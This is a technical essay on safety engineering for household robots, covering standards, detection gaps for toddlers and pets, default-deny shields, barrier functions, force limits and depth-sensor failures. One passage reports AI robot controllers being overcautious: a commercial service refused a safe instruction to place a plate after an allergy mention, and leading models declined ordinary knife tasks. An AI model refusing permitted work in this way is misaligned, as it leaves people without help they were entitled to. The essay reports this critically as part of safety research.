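A revision has been under way for several years. The draft circulated for comment, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), still calls for manufacturers to consider whether data from two related standards suit elderly people and children. One of those standards covers how quickly parts of the human body approach a machine, which helps determine how early the machine must react. A distance that gives the machine enough time to react to an adult's reach may be too short for a toddler's dash.

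The 2014 scope includes domestic animals and property "where appropriate", while the draft is "limited primarily to human safety", which makes pets less central but doesn't forbid protecting them. The draft also excludes cleaning robots and lawnmowers that other standards cover, and these are the robots most likely to meet a pet at floor level. A robot with several uses is still covered if one of them falls within the draft's scope, so a humanoid that both vacuums and carries tea would have to comply.

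In June 2026, the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed a final draft in the approval phase. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports criticism from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, that the proposed update covers hazard identification and risk assessment but doesn't set limits or propose test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft has clauses on speed, force and object sensing, and an example of how to evaluate braking distance. Lee's criticism is therefore strongest where safety depends on who is in front of the robot, because a braking test with a standard obstacle can't show whether the robot would have recognised a baby under a blanket.

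### Better data, other sensors and one protective class

The most direct remedy is to train detectors on the people they miss. Huang and colleagues used a game engine to generate sets of 70,000 pictures of wheelchair users, taking recorded or computer-generated human movements and fixing the legs to a virtual wheelchair. Further training on these pictures made pose models better at detecting wheelchair users and locating their joints. This is encouraging because synthetic pictures don't require anyone to travel to a laboratory, and the same approach could produce pictures of toddlers under tables without putting a toddler near a robot.

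Synthetic data can still reflect its makers' assumptions. Huang and colleagues discarded movements with a lot of leg motion and added only small random rotations to the seated legs, so a person who pushes the wheelchair along with one foot would be poorly represented. Checking for such gaps requires real images. Lamsal and colleagues have released 6,846 images of wheelchair scenes, with 8,324 people labelled by hand, many of them partly hidden.

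A second kind of sensor could help because it fails for different reasons. A thermal camera detects body heat in the dark and doesn't rely on recognizing a child's appearance. Radar can detect the small movements of breathing, sometimes through a blanket. But thermal cameras can miss a person under a thick duvet or a tortoise close to room temperature, as tortoises often are, and they also pick up heat from radiators and warm laundry. Radar has trouble picking out breathing while the robot itself is moving, which is when detection matters most.

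Suppose a camera misses 20% of toddlers and a thermal sensor misses 10%. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same toddler only 2% of the time. But a toddler under a duvet is hard for both sensors to detect, so the true figure would be higher, perhaps much higher. Using both sensors also increases false alarms. If each wrongly reports a living thing 5% of the time, a robot that reacts to either will respond to false alarms nearly 10% of the time.

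All these sensors could feed a single proposition, `near_living`, which would be true whenever something nearby might be alive. If it replaced `near_person` and `near_animal` in the hot-drink rule, a warm or breathing shape would count even if no detector could identify it. Designers could also put dolls, soft toys and heaps of bedding in the protective class, to cover the toddler whom the detector classified as a doll. Under the hot-drink rule, the robot would then only have to go round a few toys. But a rule against touching anything in that class would prevent a robot that tidies up toys from doing most of its work, so the class may have to be larger for some rules than for others.

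Even a broadly defined class fails when no sensor registers anything, so slower movement and softer surfaces are more dependable in that case. Paez-Granados and Billard found that limiting speed around vulnerable people was the most effective measure in their model, followed by the choice of material. A rubber covering reduced peak head acceleration by up to 82%. The rubber works for everyone, unlike a speed limit that applies only around children and so depends on detecting them.

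The knife needs a different rule, because `near_living` does not distinguish a toddler from an adult cook. The rule could allow a handover only when the detector positively recognises an adult. A toddler whom the detector missed or mistook for a doll would then not be given the knife, although a child mistaken for an adult still would.

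## Restricting action near anything unrecognized

A default-deny policy restricts a robot's actions near anything it has not positively recognised as safe. For example, the robot may hand a knife only to someone it has positively recognised as an adult. The idea is old in computer security, where designers grant access only by explicit permission because they expect to overlook some cases in any large system and want those cases to end in a refusal. Under default-deny, the tea-carrying robot could stop short of the cat even if nobody had thought about cats. It would also stop for umbrellas and unfamiliar vases, and stopping is sometimes dangerous.

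### A third truth value

Default-deny needs a way to record that something is unknown. *Towards Proved Formal Specification and Verification of STL Operators as Synchronous Observers* (2023) uses Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic (true, false and unknown) to monitor temporal rules. In this logic, "A and B" is false if either part is false, and "A or B" is true if either part is true, even when the other part is unknown. Otherwise, an unknown part makes the whole statement unknown.

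A cautious shield permits an action only if the rule holds under every way of resolving the unknowns:

permit(a) ⇔ φ holds for every r: U → {true, false}

Here φ is the rule, U is the set of propositions whose values would be unknown after action a, and r is one possible assignment of values to those propositions.

Suppose the perception network rejects the cat in the hallway as unfamiliar instead of classifying it as a cushion. The robot is holding tea, so `holding_hot` is true. The unfamiliar thing might be a person, so `near_person` is unknown. The step would break the hot-drink rule if the thing were a person, so the shield blocks it. With an empty gripper, `holding_hot` would be false and the rule would hold whether or not the thing was a person, so the robot could pass.

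Kleene's logic is quick to compute but sometimes restricts the robot more than necessary. Suppose the robot may push only mugs and cups, and it has established that an object is one or the other. "It is a mug" and "it is a cup" are both unknown, so Kleene's logic makes "it is a mug or a cup" unknown too, and the robot leaves the object alone. Checking every combination of true and false values that fits what the robot has established would show that the statement is true, but this can take much longer, since ten independent unknowns have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million. Kleene's logic never makes a rule true when one of these combinations would break it, so a shield can try it first and check the combinations only if the result is "unknown".

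An unknown value can also come from missing or late data. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) gives a monitor three truth values because gaps in its record may be filled later. A value can also be unknown because it depends on future events. In *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026), a rule counts as true only if every possible continuation of the recording satisfies it. A shield can't wait for a rule that starts with G to count as true, because the robot could still break it at any later moment. The shield must instead require a next step that is safe however the unknown values turn out and that leaves the robot able to stay safe afterwards.

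*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds this condition into the shield's game. The shield tracks every state the robot might be in, and permits an action only if the robot can stay safe afterwards, whichever state results. It needs a list of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. For rules about avoiding bad states, the guarantee still holds if the list includes transitions that never happen, but not if it omits some that do. The designers would therefore need to include states with "something unrecognised" in the hallway, and allow it to move as fast as a cat.

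### Forbidden things and permitted things

The third truth value protects the cat only because the robot can't rule out that the cat is a person. If the detector recognises the cat as a cat, `near_person` is false again and the robot carries the tea past it, so better recognition would make this robot less safe around cats.

A list of permitted things avoids this. The rule becomes

`G(holding_hot → all_near_cleared)`

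where `all_near_cleared` is true only if the robot has positively recognised everything within a metre as something a hot drink may approach, such as a wall, table or bookcase. The table compares three versions of the rule when the robot is holding tea.

| In the hallway | Forbidden list, two values | Forbidden list, three values | Permitted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, recognised | blocked | blocked | blocked |
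| Cat, rejected as unfamiliar | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Cat, recognised as a cat | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Umbrella, rejected as unfamiliar | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Toddler, mistaken for a doll | allowed | allowed | allowed if dolls are on the list |
| Cat, not detected at all | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The main advantage of a permitted list is that its omissions are easy to notice. If designers leave umbrella stands off the list, the robot stops in front of one and the family complains. An omission from a forbidden list goes unnoticed until the robot does something harmful, such as spilling tea on a cat.

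Complaints also put pressure on the manufacturer to expand the list. If it adds cushions, the shield will no longer protect a sleeping cat that the detector mistakes for a cushion. It would be safer to leave off any class that the detector confuses with people or animals, and to keep separate lists for different actions, because a robot could reasonably carry tea past a cushion but not drop a heavy box on one.

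The case in the last row is harder to fix, because a list can't apply to something the robot hasn't detected. Default-deny would have to cover space as well as objects, treating a patch of floor as occupied until a depth sensor shows it is empty. Even then, the robot could pull the lamp cord and drag the glass pitcher off the table, because it would recognise both objects and find them on the list.

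### Learned filters and permission for each action

Default-deny can also work without written propositions. A world model is a neural network that predicts how each action will change a robot's latent state, a compressed summary of its camera images. A latent safety filter uses these predictions to override actions that would make a failure unavoidable. An ordinary latent safety filter can miss unfamiliar hazards because the world model may confidently predict a safe outcome in a situation unlike any in its training data.

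Uncertainty-aware latent safety filters, introduced in 2025, treat such situations as failures. One way to find them is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. The filter then computes a safety value for each latent state z:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}

Here z′ is the predicted next state after action a. The margin ℓ(z) is negative if z is a known failure, or if the predictors disagree about it by more than a set limit. If V(z) is negative, no sequence of actions can avoid both failure and excessive uncertainty, so the filter has to step in before the robot reaches z. For example, if the predictors disagree too much about where a stack of plates will land after a sideways pull, the filter blocks the pull as if it were certain to break them. But predictors trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, they might all mistake a cat for a cushion.

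*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of default-deny to robot arms controlled by general-purpose AI models. The controlling model has no standing permission to move the arm. A second, faster model uses the current camera images to score the task, each proposed action, and each gripper opening or pouring movement within a longer action. The software blocks anything that doesn't score above a threshold. In one of the 92 simulated tasks, the robot has to put a dumbbell in a laundry basket, and a cat jumps into the basket while the arm is lifting the dumbbell. Checking again just before the gripper opens is valuable here because the basket was empty when the task began.

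With GPT-6 Astra in control, the share of harmful runs fell from 11.2% to zero in 276 simulated runs, while safe successes rose slightly, from 79.0% to 80.8%. Zero harmful runs out of 276 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Harm included near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. With the weaker GPT-6 Luna, the share of harmful runs fell from 61.2% to 12.7%. The checks added about four seconds to an average run of just over four minutes. With a general-purpose model as the reviewer, each check took about 20 seconds, and a task needed ten or more checks.

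LEASH withholds permission by default, but its reviewer can approve an action without recognising everything in view. If the reviewer overlooks a tortoise beside the basket, the action can still get a high score. The system also doesn't check for new hazards during a long movement unless the gripper is about to open or pour.

### How often caution is mistaken

Suppose a robot wrongly rejects 1% of familiar objects, and a task involves 200 independent judgements. The chance of at least one false alarm is

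1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

The robot would average two false alarms per task. To bring the chance of any false alarm during a task down to 10%, it could wrongly reject only about one familiar object in 1,900. The rejection rules in the earlier comparison had thresholds that rejected 5% of familiar objects, which would cause about ten false alarms per task.

A robot in a real home sees the same objects again and again, so its judgements are not independent. If the 200 judgements consist of ten looks at each of 20 objects, and the robot always makes the same judgement about the same object, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 18%. But the alarms would be harder to clear, because a robot that finds a particular lamp unfamiliar would do so on every look, and probably again the next day.

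Scarbro and Mangal measured how often shields left a robot stuck in small simulated tasks, counting a run as stuck if the shield blocked every available action. In a task where the robot had to avoid obstacles but received just three different observations for 50 possible states, a shield that worked from a single best estimate failed in 16% of runs and got stuck in 52%. Their more cautious shield, which considered a range of possible detector error rates, failed in 6% and got stuck in 80%. The shield from Carr and colleagues, which allows an action only if it is safe in every state the robot could be in, failed in 1–2% and got stuck in 98–99%. In a pole-balancing task where observations nearly always identified the state, all the shields completed about 97–99% of runs safely and none got stuck.

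A home robot that recognises almost everything around it would be closer to the pole-balancing case, so better perception is probably the best way to make default-deny practical. A probability threshold can also help. The shield from Carr and colleagues treats a possibility with a 49% chance the same as one with a 0.01% chance, whereas a shield with a threshold could ignore the second. However, the threshold relies on accurate probabilities, and those are least reliable for things the robot has never seen.

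AI models can be too cautious even without a formal shield. Zhu and colleagues tested the Dream API, a commercial service for controlling robots, in 39 simulated runs. They recorded no harm, but only 28.2% of the runs succeeded safely. After a user had mentioned a peanut allergy, the service refused a safe instruction to place a plate. On a physical robot, four leading general-purpose models never safely moved a cleaver around a person's hand or handed someone a small knife. Two of them had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. A low harm rate therefore means little without the success rate, because a robot can avoid most harm by not acting.

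### The freezing-robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) found that in sufficiently complex surroundings, existing planners classified every forward path as unsafe. In this "freezing-robot problem", the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though people could usually get through.

One apparent cause is uncertainty about where people will go. When a planner predicts each person's movement separately, the uncertainty grows with every second it predicts ahead, until the areas where people might be fill the room. Many researchers therefore tried to improve the predictions. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect predictions wouldn't solve the problem, because the planner would still treat people's paths as fixed. Each extra person would leave less room for the robot, and in a dense enough crowd no path would remain.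 Even a few people walking side by side can force the robot into a long detour. Uncertainty in the predictions makes this worse.

Trautman and Krause's answer was that people make room for each other. In the version Trautman later tested, the planner predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. It starts with separate predictions for each of them and multiplies their joint probability by a factor for every pair at every moment:

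1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same spot, about 0.40 at distance h, and 0.99 at 3h. This makes near-collisions very unlikely, and in the most likely combinations both sides move over a little. The robot follows its own part of the best combination. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that everyone will give way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive. If someone doesn't move over, the robot corrects its prediction from new observations and goes around them.

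Trautman tested the method in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, with 488 runs across several planners. At nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is strong evidence for modelling cooperation in crowds, although the robot relied on overhead cameras to track people. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) gives the same diagnosis.

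Cooperation helps much less in the household version of the problem, because an unfamiliar vase can't move out of the robot's way and a sleeping cat probably won't. The robot in the dining hall knew that it was surrounded by people but not how they would respond to it. A better model of how people walk would not help the robot in the hallway, because it doesn't know what is in front of it. Crowds also disperse, whereas the vase keeps blocking the robot until somebody moves it or tells the robot what it is.

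Homes also leave little room to go around things. If a hallway is 1.2 metres wide and the robot must stay a metre from anything unfamiliar, a single umbrella against one wall leaves a gap of 20 centimetres, so the robot can be blocked even without a crowd.

A robot can avoid some of these situations by checking before it starts. Carr and colleagues warn that a shield that only avoids bad states may eventually block every action. Their shields also require the goal to remain reachable, which keeps the robot out of dead ends. In the tea example, the robot would check the hallway before picking up the mug. Meng and Cruz (2026), in *Initiation Safety*, similarly argue that in social behaviour a robot should first decide whether to begin a hard-to-undo action, such as an uninvited grasp or a step into someone's space.

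### When stopping is dangerous

Default-deny is safe only if the robot has something safe to do when it refuses an action, and the usual choice is to stop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot systems, warns that stopping isn't always safe and describes the three kinds of stop in machinery standards. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on. Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, except where keeping the power on prevents other hazards. Cutting the power can make a robot drop its load or fall over, so a robot holding hot tea may need to keep its arm powered.

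How a robot slows down also matters. Suppose an arm carrying a full mug of tea can either stop abruptly in 0.7 seconds and spill it, or stop smoothly in 0.9 seconds without spilling. At half a metre per second with roughly steady braking, the smoother stop adds about 5 centimetres to the stopping distance. Avoiding the spill is worth the extra distance, but the shield has to allow for it before the robot gets too close.

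A walking robot may need to take another step to stop. A simple model treats the robot as a pendulum balanced on its foot. The robot can come to rest without stepping only if the point v/√(g/h) ahead of its centre of mass is over the foot, where v is its forward speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravity. At half a metre per second and a height of 0.8 metres, that point is about 14 centimetres ahead. If the foot reaches only 12 centimetres ahead, the robot has to take another step or fall, and the shield may have blocked that step because of the cat.

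Even a robot on wheels may not be safe standing still. If a toddler walks up to it while it waits with the tea, `near_person` becomes true and the hot-drink rule is broken, although the robot hasn't moved. If people can walk up to the robot in the shield's model, waiting with a hot drink isn't a winning strategy in the game. The robot must be able to back away fast enough or put the drink out of reach before the child arrives.

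Tsai and colleagues call this a problem of "protection viability", meaning whether the robot still has a justified way to satisfy its safety constraints. They distinguish it from "protection validity", meaning whether those constraints still express the right safety requirement in the current situation. One change can undermine both. Suppose the robot plans to put the tea on a low table if anything blocks its way, and then a toddler comes into the room. A rule that covers only carrying the tea no longer covers the danger, and the low table is no longer a safe place to put it. If the robot detects the toddler too late, it may have no safe option left. Their position paper proposes preserving both properties as a research agenda, but doesn't show how to do so in a home.

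Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, offer some of the mathematics. Instead of proving that a robot's normal behaviour is safe, they prove that it can still switch to a trusted recovery behaviour. They surround the recovery path with a "tube" of states from which recovery works. If the robot switches at time τ while it is inside the tube, its distance d from the path shrinks at least exponentially:

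d(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) d(τ)

If γ is 2 per second, at most 14% of the distance would remain after one second. The robot can take any action inside the tube, as long as it switches before leaving. The researchers tested the method on a simulated quadrotor and on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain.

For the tea-carrying robot, the recovery behaviour might be to put the mug on the kitchen counter. The tube would contain the positions and speeds from which the robot could still reach the counter safely. This is a better requirement than always being able to stop, but the proof assumes that every state in the tube is safe. A cat asleep on the counter would break that assumption, and the robot could discover this only by detecting the cat.

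### Choosing a milder response

A shield can respond with something between carrying on and stopping completely. The table lists some of these responses for a wheeled robot with an arm. The times are rough estimates.

| Response | Information needed | Time | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | that something unfamiliar is ahead | under a second | something that approaches the robot |
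| Keep distance | where the thing is and where there is free space | a few seconds | a narrow hallway |
| Look again | a view from another angle or sensor | a few seconds | a repeat of the same mistake |
| Ask | an answer from someone who can identify the thing | seconds to minutes | an empty house or a careless answer |
| Set down the load | a clear, stable surface out of a child's reach | 20 seconds or more | no suitable surface nearby |
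| Retreat | a recent view of the space behind the robot | several seconds | a pet that has followed it |

Slowing down is usually the best first response because it requires the least information and gives the robot time for the other responses. A speed limit based only on distance doesn't require recognition. *Physical AI* recommends choosing fallbacks that don't rely on the component that has failed. A robot with a faulty camera, for instance, may still be able to brake, but it shouldn't count on finding a clear surface for the mug.

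A second look can greatly reduce false alarms. If the robot wrongly rejects 1% of familiar objects on each look, and the errors are independent, it would reject the same object twice only 0.01% of the time. The chance of a false alarm in a task with 200 judgements would then fall from 87% to about 2%. But a second look also gives a dangerous object another chance to pass. The best rejection rule in the earlier comparison accepted 44% of unfamiliar objects. If the robot carried on unless both looks rejected the object, it would accept about 69% of them. A better rule would let a second look clear an object only when that look provides new evidence, such as a close view of an umbrella's handle.

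People can often identify an object at once, but they can't be the robot's emergency brake. *Physical AI* notes that if a person takes longer to respond than the situation allows, the robot needs a safe way to wait. The survey describes ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help when a situation looks new or the task seems likely to fail. In a study with ten people supervising simulated robots, it reduced the burden on them and improved the robots' results. However, its estimate of risk concerned failure at the task, not injury. Frequent questions could also become a hazard. With two false alarms per task and ten tasks a day, a family would face 20 questions a day, and might soon start saying yes without looking. (Conformal prediction can help calibrate when a robot should ask.)

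Setting down a load takes too long to be an emergency response. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) reports median times of 9.7 seconds for planning and 8.8 seconds for movement across 165 recoveries by a robot arm. The typical recovery moved only the arm, so putting down a full mug would probably take longer. A toddler walking at one metre per second could cross most homes in that time. The robot should therefore choose a surface before it enters the hallway and keep checking that the surface is still reachable.

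Even with the mug safely on the counter, the robot isn't ready to resume. *Physical AI* treats reaching a safe state, restoring the conditions for the task and continuing the task as separate achievements. Before picking up the mug again, the robot needs to check that the area is clear, the mug is stable and someone still wants the tea. If the unfamiliar thing is still in the hallway, the robot needs another route or a person's help.

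## Geometric safety layers that need no recognition

A geometric safety layer limits a robot's motion according to where nearby surfaces are, without identifying the objects. It treats a cat, an umbrella and an unfamiliar vase all as space the robot must not enter, so it is probably the best protection against collisions with things that no rule covers. It protects much less against other kinds of harm, because many dangers in a home depend on what an object is or what the robot is carrying. Depth sensors also give wrong readings on some household surfaces.

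### From depth readings to a distance map

In most of these layers, a sensor measures the distance to surfaces, software combines the readings into a map, and a filter slows or redirects any movement that would bring the robot too close to something.

The map usually starts as an occupancy grid, which divides the room into small cells and stores the probability that each is occupied. In *STEAP* (2018), a motion-planning system, every cell starts at 0.5 because the robot has no information yet. Sensor readings then raise or lower that probability. For example, if an "occupied" reading is 7/3 times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one, each "occupied" reading multiplies the odds by 7/3. Two of them raise the odds from 1:1 to 49:9, a probability of about 84%.

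The software then converts the grid into a signed distance field, which gives the distance from any point to the nearest surface. The distance is positive in free space and negative inside an object. *STEAP* did this in real time for a space of about 8 by 6 by 1.5 metres, divided into roughly 2.7 million 3-centimetre cells.

These maps contain errors, so the robot needs extra room. *Voxblox* (2016), a widely used mapping method, recommends enlarging the robot's bounding box by 8.5% plus 0.3 times the width of a map cell. For a robot 50 centimetres wide and a map with 5-centimetre cells, this adds about 6 centimetres.

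### The cost of caution about unseen space

*STEAP* counts a cell as occupied if its probability of being occupied is 0.5 or more, so places the sensor has never observed count as obstacles. This reverses the closed-world assumption. For example, a robot that hasn't looked behind the sofa treats that space as occupied, so it won't back into a toddler sitting there.

Oleynikova, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Local Exploration for Replanning in Cluttered Unknown Environments for Micro-Aerial Vehicles*, used the same convention on a small drone and found that it often left the planner stuck. In an office, the drone stopped short of its goal above a table, and the pilot had to step in. The grey tables and a white projector screen had too little texture for the drone's stereo camera to measure, so the air above the tables stayed "unknown". White walls and plain worktops could cause the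 same problem in a home. The drone's sensors also couldn't observe the space it already filled at the start, so the researchers had to mark a small area around it as free by hand.

A drone that treats unseen space as free could fly up into a ceiling that its camera hasn't captured. In dense simulated forests, a planner that made this assumption when choosing new waypoints reached the goal least often of the five tested, because it kept choosing the same blocked path. The method proposed in the study sent the drone to places that would reveal more of the map while bringing it closer to the goal. Similarly, a home robot could look around a corner before turning it.

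A map's record of free space also goes out of date. A cat can walk into a cell that the robot saw empty five seconds ago, so a home robot should mark cells as "unknown" again if its sensor hasn't checked them recently. The sooner it does this, the more often it has to stop and look.

### Mapping by touch

Some places, such as the cupboard under a sink, are too dark or cluttered for a camera. *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (Saleem, Yuan and Likhachev, 2025) maps such places by touch alone. The software compares the torques in the arm's joints with the torques expected from the arm's own movement. A large difference means that the arm has hit something, so it stops and backs up, and the software plans another path. The software marks the space the arm has swept through as free and the estimated point of contact as occupied. A neural network then predicts where the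 rest of the obstacle is, using patterns such as that a pipe usually runs across the whole cupboard.

| Task on a real arm, average of 20 runs | Attempts, touch only | Time, touch only | Attempts, with predictions | Time, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a valve behind pipes | 11.0 | 360 s | 3.8 | 176 s |
| Fetch an object from a cluttered shelf | 12.6 | 408 s | 4.1 | 138 s |

In simulation, the version with predictions succeeded in all the valve tasks and 94% of the shelf tasks, compared with 83% and 52% for touch alone. The network's predictions only guide the search and never rule out a path completely, so a wrong prediction wastes time but can't make a possible task impossible.

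However, every attempt except the last ends in a collision, so even the better version hits something about three times per task. That is acceptable if the obstacles are pipes, but not if one could be a sleeping cat. The system also located the contact to within 4 centimetres only 73% of the time. Touch works best as a backup for vision, or in places where nothing fragile or alive is likely to be.

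### How a barrier function limits a command

A control barrier function turns the distance map into a limit on each motion command. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or more wherever the robot is safe. A natural choice for h is the map's distance to the nearest surface minus a margin.

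The robot's state x changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes how the state changes without a command, and g describes the command's effect. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ∇h·(f + gu). The gradient ∇h points in the direction that increases h fastest, which is directly away from the nearest surface.

The robot stays safe if h never falls below zero. In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo proved that this holds exactly when h is not decreasing at any point where h = 0. But a filter that enforced only this would do nothing until the robot reached the margin, and would then demand an instant stop. A filter that never let h decrease would be worse, because the robot could never move closer to anything. The modern condition is a compromise:

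∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the robot can approach an obstacle quickly from far away but only slowly when it is near. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a simple choice, α(h) = κh for some positive constant κ. Then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−κt), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

Many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the planner's original command, u_nom, by solving a quadratic program:

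minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h)

Suppose a robot drives straight towards an obstacle it does not recognise, with a margin of 0.3 metres and κ = 1.5 per second. If d is the distance to the obstacle, then h = d − 0.3 and the condition becomes u ≤ 1.5(d − 0.3). The planner's speed command is a constant 0.6 metres per second.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest speed allowed | Speed after the filter |
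|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.2 | 1.8 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.4 | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 m | −0.1 | −0.15 m/s | backs away at 0.15 m/s |

The last row shows that if noise or a modelling error takes the robot past the margin, the same condition moves it back out. The filter also does not change sideways motion, so a robot that approaches at an angle tends to slide around the obstacle.

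The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the filter's commands. In the example, the filter starts to slow the robot 0.4 metres before the margin. If the robot can brake at only 0.4 metres per second squared without spilling the tea, it needs 0.45 metres to stop and enters the margin. Reducing κ to 0.6 fixes this, because the slowdown then starts a metre before the margin and never requires braking at more than 0.36 metres per second squared.

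The filter also has to account for the obstacle's speed, though it doesn't have to identify the obstacle. If a cat walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 1.5(d − 0.3) − 0.5. At a distance of half a metre, the robot should back away at at least 0.2 metres per second, whereas a filter that assumed a stationary obstacle would let it advance at up to 0.3.

It is less clear how often such a filter would interrupt ordinary housework, where the robot is always close to something. Agarwal's arm filter reduced task completion only slightly, but it guarded a single object, whereas a purely geometric filter would have to guard every surface on the table.

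### Separation distances and force limits from factories

For years, factories have used safety limits that don't depend on what kind of object the robot encounters. ISO/TS 15066 describes four ways for people and robots to work together safely. Most of its content is now in the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Two of the four methods suit a robot that moves near people.

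Speed-and-separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people that it can always stop before they reach it. The minimum distance is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table shows this calculation for an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second that takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | how far the person moves before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
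| S_r | how far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.05 m |
| S_s | how far the robot moves while braking | 0.075 m |
| C | how far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | error in the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| S_p | total | about 0.94 m |

The 1.6 metres per second is the walking speed the standards assume if the robot doesn't measure people's speed. A cat running at 5 metres per second would raise S_h to 2 metres. If the sensor is too coarse to detect an outstretched arm, C could be 0.85 metres, which would bring the total for a person to about 1.7 metres, more than the width of most hallways.

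In a factory, the layout is fixed, so the system can treat anything that isn't part of it as a person. This is much harder in a home, where chairs and bags move every day. If the robot treated every surface as a person, it couldn't get within 0.94 metres of a table to put the tea down. If it treated only moving things as people, a sleeping cat would get no protection. So separation monitoring probably needs some recognition to be practical at home.

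Power-and-force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. The specification treats the collision as a spring being compressed by a moving mass. Setting the energy of the movement, ½μv², equal to the energy stored in the spring, F²/2k, gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R)

F_max is the force limit for the body part, k is its stiffness, m_H is its effective mass and m_R is the robot's effective mass. For a brief impact on an adult's chest, the specification sets F_max at 280 newtons, k at 25,000 newtons per metre and m_H at 40 kilograms. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 5 kilograms, μ is 4.4 kilograms and the speed limit is about 0.84 metres per second.

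Pain also depends on the shape of what hits the person. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32, raising the speed until it hurt. A wedge with a 5-millimetre edge typically caused pain at a lower force than a cylinder with a 40-millimetre radius. They concluded that a single force limit for each body part may not be enough for robots of different shapes. Pain thresholds also vary widely between people. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* tested 29 body parts in 40 men and found that pain began at average forces of 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the body part. At both ends of that range, the standard deviation was more than half the average.

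*Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* notes that the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on experiments with healthy adults and don't necessarily apply to children, elderly people or patients. The specification is also meant for industrial robots, not home robots. ISO's standard for personal care robots excludes industrial robots, which ISO 10218 covers. A home-robot maker can use the formulas in ISO/TS 15066, but has to justify the limits for the people who live with the robot.

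A humanoid can also hurt someone by falling on them, which limits on arm force do not prevent. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and warn that one that falls could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. If the centre of mass of a robot of that weight drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 520 joules, roughly 300 times the energy of the 5-kilogram arm at its speed limit.

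### Surfaces that fool depth sensors

Every method that relies on a depth map fails if the sensor reports empty space where there is a surface. *When Depth Lies* (2026), a benchmark built around mirrors, notes that transparent objects can produce either no reading or the depth of whatever is behind them. A cautious robot stops when a reading is missing, because the map cell stays unknown, but a wrong reading marks the cell as free.

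Suppose the robot in the earlier example approaches a glass door with a wall two metres behind it. When the robot is 0.3 metres from the glass and should stop, the sensor measures 2.3 metres, the distance to the wall. The filter calculates h = 2.0, allows up to 3 metres per second, and lets the robot drive into the door at 0.6 metres per second. The barrier condition holds the whole time for the distances in the map, just as the hot-drink rule held for the wrong label when the detector mistook the toddler for a doll.

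Software can repair some of these readings. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate where the glass is and scales the estimate to match the sensor's reliable readings. When glass fills most of the image, this method can return plausible but wrong depths. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) is more cautious and keeps unreliable readings out of the map, on the grounds that a false surface can be more dangerous than a gap. That seems right for a home robot, as long as the robot treats the gaps as occupied. Reflections from shiny floors can also create phantom obstacles or hide real boundaries.

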